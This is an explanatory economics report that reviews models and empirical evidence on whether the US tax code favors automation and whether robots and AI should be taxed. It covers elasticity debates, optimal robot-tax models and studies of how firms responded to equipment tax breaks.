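The paper's baseline of 0.65 is far below all of these. It comes from studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and Spain, which found elasticities of 0.2 to 0.65 over four to eight years. The Danish study also used a model of lifetime saving to estimate long-run elasticities of 0.58 for wealthy households and 1.15 for the very wealthy, assuming a 5% return after tax. With a 7% return, these rise to 1 and 1.9. Zwick (2020) pointed out this sensitivity in *Discussion of "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?"*. But even with an elasticity of 1.9, the tax code of the 2010s would be biased against labor.

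Zwick's larger objection was that a response estimated in a small group of wealthy households may not describe the whole supply of capital. He cited a 2008 study by Christopher House and Matthew Shapiro, who used the first round of bonus depreciation to estimate elasticities of 6 to 14. If the labor rate is 25.5%, the 5% rate that followed the 2017 reform would be about right at an elasticity of 6 and too high at 14. However, House and Shapiro studied a temporary tax break, which encourages firms to buy sooner. The model depends on how much wealth people would choose to hold under a permanent tax. The wealth-tax studies come closer to measuring that, though only in a few small countries.

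Robert Hall, one of the economists behind the user-cost formula, thought any elasticity of capital supply below 1 was extremely low. He cited a 1970s argument that the supply is infinitely elastic, and suggested that the optimal tax on capital would then be around 10%, not 27%. The paper's own formula would give zero in that case. Hall also argued that evidence on typical savers is irrelevant because wealthy people supply most of the capital. The Danish estimates, however, cover the wealthy. They are higher for the richest households, as Hall would expect, but far from infinite.

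Acemoglu replied that a single firm may be able to get as much capital as it wants at the going price, but the total supply still depends on how much households save. He considered infinite elasticity a convenient assumption that the evidence does not support. He said the best studies put the elasticity at around 0.7, though he called the research noisy. Restrepo added that the gains in employment and welfare remained in tests with higher elasticities.

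The 2020 paper also departs from common practice by requiring the government to balance its budget in every period. Many older models let the government build up savings and fund itself from the returns, which is one reason they concluded that capital taxes should eventually fall to zero. According to Korinek and Lockwood (2026), the standard advice for today's economies is to rely mainly on taxes on earnings and broad taxes on consumption. A 27% tax on capital would be right only if both the elasticities and the budget rules were as Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo assume. A smaller increase from the current rate of a few percent would require much weaker assumptions.

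### Worker power and foreign competition

In a comment published with the Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo paper, the labor economist Lawrence Katz also questioned the elasticities. He noted that capital can move between countries, so the supply of capital to the United States may respond strongly to American taxes, and that labor supply may respond less than the paper assumes. If taxes change only the hours of people who already have jobs, the labor supply elasticity is about 0.33 instead of 0.7. At the tax rates of the 2010s, the bias against labor would then disappear at a capital elasticity of 1.4 instead of 2.8, and 1.4 is within the range for very wealthy Danes.

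Katz also questioned the model's labor friction. Research by Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers indicates that American workers have lost much of their bargaining power in recent decades. That narrows the gap between wages and what people would accept, which makes the friction smaller. Katz thought this could have offset the fall in capital taxes over the same period. If so, changes in the tax code do little to explain why automation became more harmful to workers. The claim that current taxes favor machines is less vulnerable to this objection because, at the paper's baseline elasticities, it holds even without the friction.

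Capital markets have frictions too, as Zwick noted, because lenders cannot fully judge a borrower's prospects. When Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo added a capital friction as large as the labor friction, the gains from moving to optimal taxes fell by about half.

Katz's objection about trade is to the model's structure rather than its numbers. The model leaves out foreign competitors, so a firm that forgoes a 5% saving loses only the saving. Suppose a company that processes claims for insurers competes with one abroad that has already automated the same task. An automation tax might protect the claims handlers' work on that task but cause the company to lose its contract and all of the handlers to lose their jobs. Katz cited French research by Philippe Aghion and others (2020), which found that investment in automation raised employment in industries facing international competition but not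 in other industries. Even so-so automation may therefore save jobs at an exporter. The objection is weaker for work that must be done locally, such as repairing a burst pipe.

It may also be impossible to tell in advance which automation is so-so. Katz gave the example of self-driving long-haul trucks, which might at first displace many drivers while barely cutting costs. Later they could encourage new highways and cheap long-distance delivery of fresh food, creating new markets and local trucking jobs. The model includes no such spillovers between firms. James Poterba, another economist at the discussion, similarly argued that equipment in general may deserve lighter taxes if it helps spread new technology.

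Acemoglu agreed that how an automation tax would work in practice needed more thought. If the tax proved unworkable, he said, the government could still raise welfare by reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes.

Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was disappointed that the paper offered no direct evidence on how taxes affect automation. Tax rates differ between countries, industries and types of investment, and he expected these differences to affect which technologies firms choose. The model assumes that firms respond to taxes in this way.

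### Applying the model to AI

The MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026) brings the 2020 figures for the optimal rates and the 10.15% automation tax into the debate about AI without recalculating them. Those figures are based on the taxes of the 2010s and on technologies such as industrial robots and conventional software. Effective tax rates on software have since fallen, which would make the measured bias larger. AI could also change the production side of the model, which may matter more.

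The case for taxing marginal automation assumes that firms have already automated every task where doing so is profitable. But a new technology may make a large group of tasks automatable at once. Firms would then automate as far as the technology allows, and even the last task they automate might save them a lot of money. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo acknowledge that their argument for limiting automation might not apply in that case.

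Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, model AI in roughly this way for the European Union. The technology determines which tasks capital can do, and each newly automated task initially saves 20% of its cost. Firms would still automate all of these tasks under a 10.15% automation tax. The model takes the pace of automation as given, so it cannot show whether taxes cause too much of it, and it assumes that everyone stays employed. In the model, the effect of automation on wages also depends on the supply of capital. Wages rise if capital is available without limit at a fixed world price, but fall if the amount of capital is fixed, because the newly automated tasks then draw capital away from other work.

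In *AI, scale and task-based theories of automation*, Lashkari, Li and colleagues study how easily AI can substitute for labor. Training a model for a task costs about the same whether the firm performs the task a thousand times or a million, so AI has a bigger advantage in large firms. They calibrated a model of computer vision to US data from 2023, using their own experiment on training costs. They project that the technology will reach 23% of firms, which employ 60% of workers, by 2035. In the model, labor's share of income falls and then recovers as the elasticity of substitution between AI and labor drops from above 1 to below 1.

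The 2020 calibration corresponds to a constant long-run elasticity of substitution of 1.2 to 1.5. When the elasticity is above 1, making machines more expensive raises labor's share of income, because firms switch to workers readily. When it is below 1, labor's share falls, because firms switch so little that they spend a larger share of their budgets on machines. If the elasticity instead fell from above 1 to below 1 over time, a general tax on AI might raise labor's share in the early years and lower it later.

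Other recent models give reasons to change taxes as automation advances even if the current code does not favor machines. *Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) concludes that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labor, which would shift the burden toward higher earners instead of cutting it for everyone. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), firms automate too much even without taxes. Each firm keeps the full saving when it replaces a worker, but the worker's reduced spending hurts all firms, so no single firm takes the whole loss into account.

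A tax on profits does not fix that problem. A firm that keeps 79% of its profits maximizes them by making the same choices as a firm that keeps all of them, so it automates just as much. Only a charge on each automated task changes the decision, so raising the corporate tax rate is not a substitute for taxing automation.

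## Models of whether robots should be taxed

In the standard theory of taxation, the best tax on robots is zero. The Diamond-Mirrlees theorem, discussed in the last section, implies that a government with good enough taxes on people should leave firms free to produce as cheaply as they can. Models that recommend a robot tax therefore drop one of the theorem's assumptions. Most of these models arrive at a tax of a few percent, often a temporary one. A recent model of AI layoffs implies a far larger tax, but only if the spending that laid-off workers give up disappears from the economy.

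### Production efficiency

Production is efficient when an economy cannot make more of one thing without making less of another. A robot tax makes production inefficient. In the first section's example, a company could process an insurance claim for $100 with handlers alone, or for $84 if an AI model did some of the work. If a tax keeps the company from using the model, each claim takes $16 more in resources than necessary. The government could instead let the company automate and use other taxes to pass part of the $16 to the handlers.

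The theorem holds only if the government has enough separate taxes to influence every relative price in the economy, including the relative pay of different kinds of worker. It would have to tax a clerk who types in claims differently from a specialist who settles complicated ones, even when both earned the same amount. Tax offices cannot do this, because they see what people earn and not what they could have earned.

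A single income tax schedule for everyone is still not enough to justify a robot tax. Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed in 1976 that taxes should leave production efficient if workers are perfect substitutes, for example if an hour of the specialist's time always does the work of four hours of the clerk's. The specialist's wage is then always four times the clerk's, and a robot tax cannot change that ratio. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this conclusion can fail when workers are not perfect substitutes. If robots replace clerks but help specialists, they widen the wage gap, and a robot tax narrows it. Most later models of robot taxes build on this result.

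### A tax until today's routine workers retire

Suppose the clerk earns $25 an hour and works 2,000 hours a year, for $50,000, while the specialist earns $100 an hour. The government wants to top up the clerk's income, but it must give the same top-up to anyone who earns $50,000. The specialist can earn that in 500 hours, so a generous top-up might tempt the specialist to work a quarter as much. If a robot tax reduces the ratio of their wages from 4 to 3.8, the specialist needs 526 hours to match the clerk. The temptation is slightly weaker, so the government can offer a slightly larger top-up. The tax is worth having if this gain exceeds the cost of producing less efficiently.

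Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, put this argument into a model of the US economy in which robots keep getting cheaper. The model defines robots as inputs that replace routine workers and complement non-routine workers. People choose a routine or non-routine occupation before they start work and cannot change it later.

Clerks who trained decades ago cannot undo their choice, so helping them discourages nobody from learning other skills, but equally generous help for future clerks would encourage more young people to become clerks. The best policy is therefore to tax robots while the older generations are still working and to stop once they retire. In the paper's last draft, from December 2020, the tax is 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next decade, 0.6% in the one after that, and then zero. The draft gives an effective rate of 1.8% under the tax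 system after the 2017 reform.

Taxes of this size would change decisions only when the worker and the software cost nearly the same. The insurer in the earlier example could pay $53,825 a year for a handler or $52,000 for software. If the seller passed on the whole tax, a 5.1% rate would raise the software's price to $54,652, and the insurer would keep the handler. At 2.2%, the software would cost $53,144, and the insurer would buy it.

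When Bill Gates revived the idea of a robot tax in 2017, he wanted it to replace the tax revenue lost along with jobs. That reason does not apply in the model, where automation raises output and total tax revenue.

Governments may find it hard to end the tax on schedule. In 2048 there will again be people who trained for routine work and cannot retrain, so the government will again have reason to tax robots to help them. Young people who expect this have less reason to learn other skills. The tax also fades only because young people can choose a better occupation. In Ctirad Slavík and Hakki Yazici's 2014 model, workers' skills never change, and the best tax on equipment rises over time and is permanent. If AI also learns to do much non-routine office work, the situation starts to look more like their model, which weakens the case for a temporary tax.

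### Small gains and changing signs

Routine workers often earn less than managers but more than cleaners, whose manual work is hard to automate. By raising routine workers' pay, a robot tax can narrow their wage gap with managers but widen their gap with cleaners.

Thuemmel (2023), *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, models all three groups. In the calibrated version, the government should subsidize robots while they are expensive and tax them once they become cheap. An earlier draft, Thuemmel (2018), had a positive tax that shrank to almost nothing as robots got cheaper. The welfare gains are small in both. In the published version, most of the gain from reform comes from adjusting the income tax, and taxing robots differently from other equipment adds close to nothing. The cost of defining and enforcing a real tax could easily use up a gain that small.

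Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, analyze the robot tax without specifying which workers do which tasks. They imagine raising the tax slightly while adjusting the income tax so that people at every point in the income distribution are as well off as before. If the government then has money left over, the robot tax was too low, and if it runs short, the tax was too high. Because nobody gains or loses, this test requires no judgment about how much inequality is acceptable. It mainly requires measuring how robots change wages at different income levels.

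They took that measurement from Acemoglu and Restrepo's research on industrial robots in the United States. *Should we tax robots?* (Dizikes, 2022) reports that the published paper arrives at a tax of 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. For the insurer's $52,000 software, a 3.7% tax would make the handler $99 cheaper than the software, while a 1% tax would leave the software $1,305 cheaper.

In a simple version of the model, the best tax falls as robots improve, even though inequality rises. The best tax depends on how much a slightly higher tax would change wages compared with how much it would distort production, and the distortion grows as robots spread. For the same reason, Costinot and Werning recommend a far lower tax on Chinese imports than on robots, because imports had a similar effect on American wages but are a much larger part of the economy. They also find that when income taxes are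 far from their best levels, large taxes or subsidies on machines can be optimal, but the gain in welfare is still minimal.

The formula depends on accurate wage measurements, and effects measured for factory robots may be a poor guide to the effects of AI that drafts letters and writes code. It also assumes competitive labor markets, without the friction that made an extra job so valuable in the last section's model. It therefore leaves out people who want work at the going wage but cannot find it.

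Nakatani and Miyamoto, in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, conclude that the best robot tax is zero. In their model of the US economy, robots compete with unskilled workers, and a separate group of capitalists owns the machines and does all the saving. Nakatani and Miyamoto made robots more productive, then found the rate of each tax that maximizes long-run welfare, holding the other taxes constant. In the model, a robot tax reduces welfare more by discouraging investment than it raises welfare through redistribution.

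That result depends heavily on how the capitalists save. They invest until their after-tax return is about 6%, so any tax reduces investment until the return recovers. This makes the supply of capital infinitely elastic in the long run, a case in which the last section's formula also gave a capital tax of zero. The welfare measure averages the percentage gains of the three groups, so gains for skilled workers and capitalists can outweigh losses for the unskilled. Nakatani and Miyamoto look only at the long run, so their result is consistent with that of Guerreiro and colleagues, whose tax also ends at zero.

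### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Martin Beraja and Nathan Zorzi (2025) drop the assumption that people can borrow to get through a bad period. Suppose a claims handler loses a $50,000 job and needs two years to train as a nurse. A handler with enough credit could spread the loss over the rest of a career, but one without it has to cut spending at once, so a dollar this year is worth much more to them than a dollar in five years.

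The insurer ignores this. It compares the cost of automating now with the later savings, discounted at the market interest rate, and may automate even when a delay would help the handler more than it would cost the insurer. A tax that slows adoption gives workers time to leave through retirement and ordinary job changes. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas point out that this problem would arise even with only one firm.

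Loans or wage insurance would address the problem more directly and let customers have the cheaper service sooner. The case for a tax is therefore strongest where the government cannot get enough money to displaced workers in time, and it weakens once those workers find new jobs.

### Firms that lay off each other's customers

Falk and Tsoukalas have a different reason for a tax, the sales that one firm's layoffs cost its rivals, and it would apply even to a government that cared only about profits. The best tax per replaced worker is the part of the worker's lost spending that falls on those rivals:

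τ* = ℓ(1 − 1/N), where ℓ = λ(1 − η)w

- w is the worker's wage,
- η (eta) is the share of the lost wage that the worker replaces through a new job or benefits,
- λ (lambda) is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products,
- ℓ is the resulting loss of spending,
- N is the number of competing firms.

Their illustrative values are 0.3 for η and 0.5 for λ. A worker who earned $50,000 then spends $17,500 less on the industry's products. With ten firms, the firm that automated loses $1,750 in sales and the other nine lose $15,750 between them, so the tax is $15,750. They assume that AI does the work for 30% of the wage, or $15,000, so the tax more than doubles the cost of using AI.

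Firms would still automate many jobs under the tax. Suppose the cost of fitting AI into the business rises steadily from $0 for the first job to $50,000 for the last. Without the tax, each firm automates 66.5% of its jobs. With the tax, it automates 35%, which maximizes the ten firms' combined profit as long as the government returns the revenue to them in equal payments.

More competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the loss. A monopolist would bear all of it, so it would not automate too much. An agreement among the ten firms would not last, since each would gain by breaking it. A universal basic income would not change a firm's decision, because it would raise sales by the same amount however many workers the firm replaced. Sharing profits with workers would help somewhat, but no firm would do it voluntarily.

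The model's weak point is its assumption that the spending is lost. Firms' owners can spend or invest the money saved on wages. In the simplest version, firms also produce the same amount however much they automate, so lower spending only reduces prices, and customers who still have an income gain what the firms lose. Falk and Tsoukalas answer that rich owners mostly buy other things, which mass-market firms cannot quickly switch to making. They argue that a fall in interest rates, which would normally turn the owners' savings into investment, fails to do so if rates are already near zero or if workers' losses are permanent.

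The evidence so far is inconclusive. Falk and Tsoukalas note that in early 2026 business investment overtook consumer spending as the main contributor to US growth, which they consider consistent with weakening demand. But heavy investment could also mean that owners' savings are returning to the economy, for example as data centers. Falk and Tsoukalas present their result as a weakness that faster displacement could expose, not as a crisis already under way.

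The size of the tax is uncertain too. Few people spend half their income on insurance, so λ = 0.5 makes sense only for an "industry" that covers much of what households buy. If λ were 0.02, the formula would give a tax of $630 per worker. Most of the lost spending would then hit firms in other industries, and the formula does not include those losses.

The tax becomes a subsidy if displaced workers move into better-paid jobs, because each firm's automation then brings its rivals more customers. Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, since workers displaced in the past have suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. They suggest spending the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the tax needed later. The tax would also lose its purpose if AI became so cheap that firms would automate every job even if they acted together. Most people would then have little income, and a tax on profits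 that paid for a basic income would address that better.

### When AI lowers the pay of office workers

Most earlier models assume that machines replace lower-paid workers. AI may instead replace people who work with words and numbers, who are often better paid. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with manual workers, cognitive workers, AI and ordinary capital such as machinery. They assume that more AI lowers cognitive pay relative to manual pay, and that more machinery does the opposite.

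While cognitive work pays better, the government wants to help manual workers without tempting cognitive workers to earn less, as with the clerk and the specialist. AI narrows the wage gap, so the best policy is to subsidize AI and tax machinery. Once AI has pushed cognitive pay so low that the government instead has to keep manual workers from cutting their earnings to the level of cognitive workers', it should tax AI and subsidize machinery. Growiec and colleagues loosely describe this reversal as happening when cognitive workers consider switching to manual jobs.

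They do not calculate a rate, so the tax could be too small to matter, as it is in Thuemmel's calibration. They also assume that nobody can change occupation. If young people could train as electricians instead of accountants, Guerreiro and colleagues' reasoning suggests that the tax should be phased out as the older accountants retire.

A government that does not know whether AI will raise or lower wages risks taxing it when it should subsidize it, or the reverse. Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, find that a fixed tax designed for AI that replaces workers causes large losses if AI turns out to complement them, and that a fixed subsidy fails if AI replaces them. They propose a rule that taxes automation when real wages fall and subsidizes it when they rise. In their comparison, only this rule improves welfare in both cases. They would tax labor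 and capital equally and add a national sales tax on the use of AI. An independent labor-market body would adjust the sales tax rate and could set it below zero.

It is hard to tell whether automation caused a fall in real wages, because they also fall when energy prices jump or a recession begins. A rule that did not separate these causes from automation would raise the tax on AI in a recession, just when firms were already cutting investment.

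### What to tax when little income comes from work

If labor's share of income falls a long way, governments will need other sources of revenue whether or not they want to slow automation. When the claims company's wage bill drops from $60 to $40 per claim, a 25.5% tax on labor raises $10.20 per claim instead of $15.30. In a January 2026 paper for Brookings, Korinek and Lockwood consider what could replace the lost revenue. According to *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026), their paper covers taxes on consumption, capital, rents (profits beyond what investors need in order to invest), computing power, tokens and AI services. It also covers sovereign wealth funds, which are publicly owned investment funds, and windfall clauses, which are companies' promises to share extraordinarily large profits.

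These options affect the choice between a worker and a machine differently. A consumption tax applies when people spend money, whether it came from wages or dividends, and doesn't make either handlers or software cheaper for an insurer. A tax on rents doesn't affect the choice either, like the tax on profits in the last section. Taxes on computing power, tokens or AI services make AI more expensive, so they discourage useful automation along with the rest. The drawback of a consumption tax is that rich owners save much of their income, and the tax collects nothing on those savings until they are spent.

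In a second paper, *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka consider how far labor's share of income could fall. In their model, production needs both physical capital, including computers and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. As long as AI is a tool that complements people's thinking, workers keep a stable share of income. If AI can do all essential thinking by itself, the supply of thinking grows quickly and physical capital becomes the bottleneck, so almost all income goes to the owners of that capital.

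Ownership is much more concentrated than earnings. The US Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. Growiec and colleagues therefore argue that only policies aimed at capital income can lastingly reduce inequality in such an economy. They prefer giving everyone a stake in capital or paying a basic income out of capital taxes.

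The framework does not specify how people decide to save, so it cannot show how much a capital tax would slow the building of computers and robots. The conclusion is also harder to apply in a country where foreigners own most of the AI, because much of the income goes abroad.

### How the models compare

In all the models in the table, taxes do not affect what machines can do or what they cost to make. A tax changes how many machines firms buy, but not which ones developers invent. The models differ in whether the aim is to reduce automation. In the wage-gap models, the tax is an indirect way of sharing the gains from automation, and the government would let firms automate freely if it could compensate the losers directly. In *The AI Layoff Trap*, the aim is less automation, because too much of it hurts owners as well as workers.

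| Model | Reason for a tax | Size | Temporary? | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond and Mirrlees | None, given good enough taxes on people | Zero | | Share the gains through other taxes |
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Older routine workers cannot retrain | 5.1%, then 2.2%, then 0.6% | Yes, until they retire | Share the gains |
| Thuemmel | Robots change wage gaps | A subsidy at first, a tax later, with almost no extra gain | No, it starts once robots are cheap | Share the gains |
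| Costinot and Werning | Robots widen wage gaps | 1% to 3.7% | May shrink as robots improve | Share the gains |
| Nakatani and Miyamoto | None in the long run | Zero | | Raise total welfare |
| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers cannot borrow | Enough to slow adoption | Weakens as workers find new jobs | Slow automation |
| *The AI Layoff Trap* | Firms ignore their rivals' lost sales | $15,750 per $50,000 job in the example | Until workers recover their income or full automation is best | Reduce automation |
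| Growiec and colleagues, on incentives | AI pushes cognitive pay too low | Not calculated | Lasts as long as the condition does | Share the gains |
| Growiec and colleagues, on redistribution | Almost all income goes to owners of capital | Not calculated | No | Share the gains |

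## What firms did when tax breaks made equipment cheaper

The models above rest on assumptions about how firms respond when taxes change the price of machines. Several natural experiments give evidence on how firms responded, because the US government has changed its tax breaks for equipment many times since 2001 and some firms gained much more than others. The factories that gained most bought more equipment and hired more people. The evidence of replacement is clearer among small businesses, which cut routine jobs while adding skilled ones, and in county data, where job growth stopped after a few years but equipment kept accumulating.

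### Scale and substitution

Studies of these tax breaks split the change in employment into a scale effect (firms grow and hire) and a substitution effect (machines take over work), much like the productivity and displacement effects of automation. A head count shows only the net change, so a company that adds ten jobs by growing and removes eight by automating looks the same as one that only adds two.

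To measure a tax break's effect, researchers need firms that received different amounts of help for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Bonus depreciation creates such differences because immediate deductions are worth more to firms that would otherwise have waited longer for them. With the 35% profit tax of the time and 7% interest, deducting half the cost of a $1,000 machine at once saved a firm about $21 compared with deducting that half in five equal yearly parts, and about $43 compared with ten.

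The tax authority sets the schedule for deducting a machine's cost largely by industry rather than by how long the machine lasts. Equipment for cutting timber has a five-year schedule, while equipment for making wood pulp and paper has a seven-year one. Plants in different industries can therefore buy similar machines and receive different tax savings.

### American factories

In *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021), Curtis, Garrett and colleagues used confidential Census Bureau data to follow the same manufacturing plants from 1997 to 2011. They compared the third of plants that gained most from bonus depreciation with the rest. The two groups followed parallel trends until 2001 and then diverged.

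| Outcome in 2011 | Plants that gained most, relative to the others |
|---|---|
| Equipment and buildings | +7.8% |
| All employees | +9.5% |
| Production workers | +11.5% |
| Other workers | +8.1% |
| Sales | About +8% |
| Average earnings | −2.7% |
| Productivity | No detectable change |

Average earnings fell because the plants hired different people, not because they cut anyone's pay. The new employees were more often young, female, Black or Hispanic, and fewer had studied beyond high school. Curtis and colleagues attribute 91% of the fall to this change in the workforce. They also rule out a rise in average earnings of more than 1.7%, so the policy added jobs without noticeably raising pay. The job gains are relative, because US manufacturing lost 5.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2017 and the tax break only slowed that decline.

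To separate scale from substitution, they estimated how much the plants' output grew. If productivity does not change, output grows at the average rate of the inputs, weighted by their share of costs. They assumed that capital makes up 20% of costs, production workers 50% and other workers 30%:

0.2 × 7.8% + 0.5 × 11.5% + 0.3 × 8.1% ≈ 10%

Growth in output alone would thus have raised employment of production workers by about 10%, roughly 90% of the rise that occurred. The rest came from plants using slightly more production workers per unit of output when machines became cheaper. Curtis and colleagues conclude that machines and production workers complement each other in modern factories. Employment of other staff rose by a little less than the 10% that growth alone would have produced, so machines replaced them to a small extent.

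The response was surprisingly large, because bonus depreciation lowered the cost of an investment by only about 2.5% on average. Capital is a fifth of costs, so this would cut a plant's total costs by 0.5%. Curtis and colleagues assume that a 1% price cut raises the quantity sold by 3.5%, so output would grow by less than 2%. For output to grow by 10% in their model, the cost of capital would have to fall by 14.5%. They attribute the difference mainly to plants getting cash sooner. An early deduction works like an interest-free loan from the government, which is worth far more than the interest saved to a plant that struggles to borrow.

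If that explanation is right, much of the hiring came from firms that already wanted to grow but lacked the money, and the tax break would do less for firms with plenty of cash. The employment gain barely changed when Curtis and colleagues tested for many other reasons that industries with slow schedules might have done better, including Chinese competition, earlier recessions and the spread of robots. The stock of equipment, which qualified for the tax break, also grew about three times as much as the stock of buildings, which mostly did not.

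Plants in the industries that adopted robots fastest raised employment the most. But robots accounted for less than 0.3% of equipment investment worldwide in those years, so the study is mainly about ordinary machinery.

### Counties with more to gain

Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato (2019), in *Tax Policy and Local Labor Market Behavior*, studied the same tax break by comparing counties. They measured the share of each county's workers in 2001 who were in industries with slow deduction schedules. In New Jersey, that share was 16% in Hunterdon County and 56% in Atlantic County. They then compared a county at the 25th percentile nationally with one at the 75th.

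Employment in the more exposed county was 1.9% higher on average from 2003 to 2012. The gain grew until 2005, slipped a little and then stayed level. Equipment kept growing and was 3.3% higher on average. Total pay rose at first, but the increase had almost disappeared by 2012, and pay per worker ended slightly lower. Industries with many of the jobs that automation later eliminated grew fastest in the early years and shrank fastest after 2006.

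Firms first bought machines and hired people to run them, and later found ways to produce with more machines per worker. Garrett and colleagues summarize this shift with the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, which they estimate rose from about zero in 2003 to above 1 by the end of the decade.

Garrett and colleagues' evidence on equipment is weaker than their evidence on jobs. Before 2002, the stock of equipment in the more exposed counties was already falling relative to other counties. The researchers had to correct for this using the trend in intellectual property, which did not qualify for the tax break. The rise in the elasticity depends on that correction.

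Applied to the whole country, their result implies 5.65 million jobs for $297.5 billion in lost tax revenue over ten years, or about $53,000 per job. Some of the gain came from people moving to the more exposed counties, and holding population constant raises the cost to $73,000 per job.

These figures are a poor guide to the current policy because they come from comparing counties. Such a comparison shows only how much better one county did than another, and adding up the differences does not give a national total. Congress's tax estimators expect the permanent return of 100% bonus depreciation to cost about $363 billion over ten years, according to the Tax Policy Center's *A Review and Assessment of the Main Business Tax Provisions* (2025). Dividing that by $53,000 per job gives almost 7 million jobs, which is not a reliable estimate of the national effect.

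### Small businesses and routine jobs

Another tax break, known as Section 179, lets small businesses deduct the cost of equipment and software immediately, up to a yearly limit. The federal limit rose from $24,000 in 2002 to $500,000 in 2010, but only some states adopted the higher limits for their own profit taxes. *Economic Stimulus at the Expense of Routine-Task Jobs* (Tuzel and Zhang, 2021) compares small firms that qualified with larger firms that did not, in states that raised their limits and states that kept them low. This comparison largely removes the effects of anything that affected all firms in a state, such as a local boom.

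They used government records on more than 800 occupations in 1.2 million workplaces. Firms that qualified bought more equipment and hired more skilled workers at once, then reduced routine jobs after a delay of up to two years. Total employment hardly changed. The 2018 draft by Tuzel and Zhang gives sizes for a $250,000 rise in a state's limit:

- The number of computers rose by 1.7%.
- Skilled jobs, such as managers and engineers, rose by about 3.5%.
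- Routine jobs, such as bank tellers and assembly line workers, fell by 6%.
- Less skilled jobs that are hard to automate, such as drivers and janitors, did not change.

State profit taxes are low, so the direct saving was tiny. At a 6% state rate, deducting the insurer's $1,000 server at once instead of over five years is worth about $5. Small firms often have trouble borrowing, which may explain part of the strong response, but a 6% drop in routine jobs still seems large for such a small incentive.

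Total employment figures alone would not show these changes. The timing also matters to politicians, because the new skilled jobs appear while the tax cut is still in the news and the routine jobs disappear later. *The Effect of Tax Incentives on U.S. Manufacturing* (Ohrn 2017) used similar differences between states and found a different sequence, in which factories invested more after their state adopted the tax breaks, but employment and production rose only several years later.

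### Machinery grants in Finland

In *Winners and Losers of Technology Grants*, Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri (2025) studied a subsidy rather than a tax break. Between 1994 and 2018, an EU program helped small and medium-sized Finnish manufacturers buy new machinery, including robots and computer-controlled cutting machines, with grants averaging about €80,000. The study compared grant winners with rejected applicants, because firms that apply are usually planning to grow and comparing them with ordinary firms would exaggerate the effect. It used machine learning on the officials' written evaluations to find winners and losers that had looked equally promising.

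Winning a grant raised employment by 23%. Revenue rose too, while productivity, labor's share of income and the mix of skills stayed the same. This may be because most of the firms wanted to expand, as about 74% said in their applications. Only 14% mentioned workforce reasons. One piston manufacturer bought a robot arm and a computer-controlled machine to make a better product. Its chief executive told the researchers, "With the old technologies, we couldn't make these pistons."

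These firms make specialized goods in small batches, and a new machine often lets them make a new product. A factory that makes millions of identical parts has more reason to use a new machine to save labor. The few grant winners that set out to automate ended up needing more skilled workers.

### Why the results differ

| Study | What firms received | Total employment | Mix of workers |
|---|---|---|---|
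| Curtis and colleagues | Faster deductions, US factories | +9.5% | Production workers gained most |
| Garrett and colleagues | Faster deductions, US counties, all industries | +1.9%, with no growth after 2005 | Pay per worker fell slightly |
| Tuzel and Zhang | Faster deductions on state taxes, US small businesses | Little change | More skilled, fewer routine |
| Hirvonen and colleagues | Grants, small Finnish manufacturers | +23% | No change |

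The percentages measure responses to incentives of different sizes, so a larger one does not mean a policy worked better. The disagreement is about whether firms also changed how they work.

Time explains some of the difference between the two studies. Like Garrett and colleagues, Curtis and colleagues found that replacing workers with machines got easier over time. But in the Curtis data, workers and machines were still complements after ten years, and employment was still rising in 2011. Differences in industry probably matter more. In the county study, only some of the exposed jobs were in factories, and the largest group, a third of them, were in hotels and restaurants.

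Firm size does not seem to explain the results on small businesses. Curtis and colleagues found similar employment gains at manufacturers with 50 or fewer workers, and the Finnish firms were also small.

The type of equipment is a better explanation. A computer can take over a clerk's filing, whereas a cutting machine needs a machinist. Among Finnish manufacturers outside the grant program, Hirvonen and colleagues found that industries that spent more on computers and software shifted toward educated workers, while those that spent more on machinery did not. This is a correlation, but it fits the effect of a British tax break for computers and communications equipment, which Tuzel and Zhang cite as mainly helping non-routine work. The explanation remains a plausible guess, though, because small businesses also bought other kinds of equipment under Section 179.

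The rise in employment does not by itself contradict the claim that the tax code causes too much automation, because Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo's model also predicts more jobs when capital gets cheaper. The evidence against the claim concerns how easily firms replace people with equipment. The model's calibration corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 1.2 to 1.5, but Curtis and colleagues reject anything above 0.14 for capital and production workers, even after allowing for business moving between plants and industries. They also cite a review of many earlier estimates, whose average is 0.9 but falls to 0.3 after a correction for journals' preference for striking results. If the low figures are right, a higher general tax on equipment would reduce factory employment and do little to shift work back to people. However, later estimates by Garrett and colleagues are close to the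 model's.

None of this tests the model's automation tax, because these tax breaks covered all kinds of equipment. Tax breaks aimed only at automation could have different effects.

### When labor costs more

An insurer that rents AI gets most of its tax advantage from avoiding payroll tax on claims handlers. For such a firm, evidence on whether expensive labor leads employers to buy machines is more relevant than evidence on tax breaks for equipment.

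Curtis and colleagues found that when tax breaks made equipment cheaper, investment rose more at less unionized plants and in states whose laws let workers avoid paying union fees. This indirect evidence fits the idea that machines and production workers complement each other, since a plant that needs people to run its machines will buy more machines where labor costs less. If high labor costs had pushed plants to automate, investment should have risen most at plants with strong unions.

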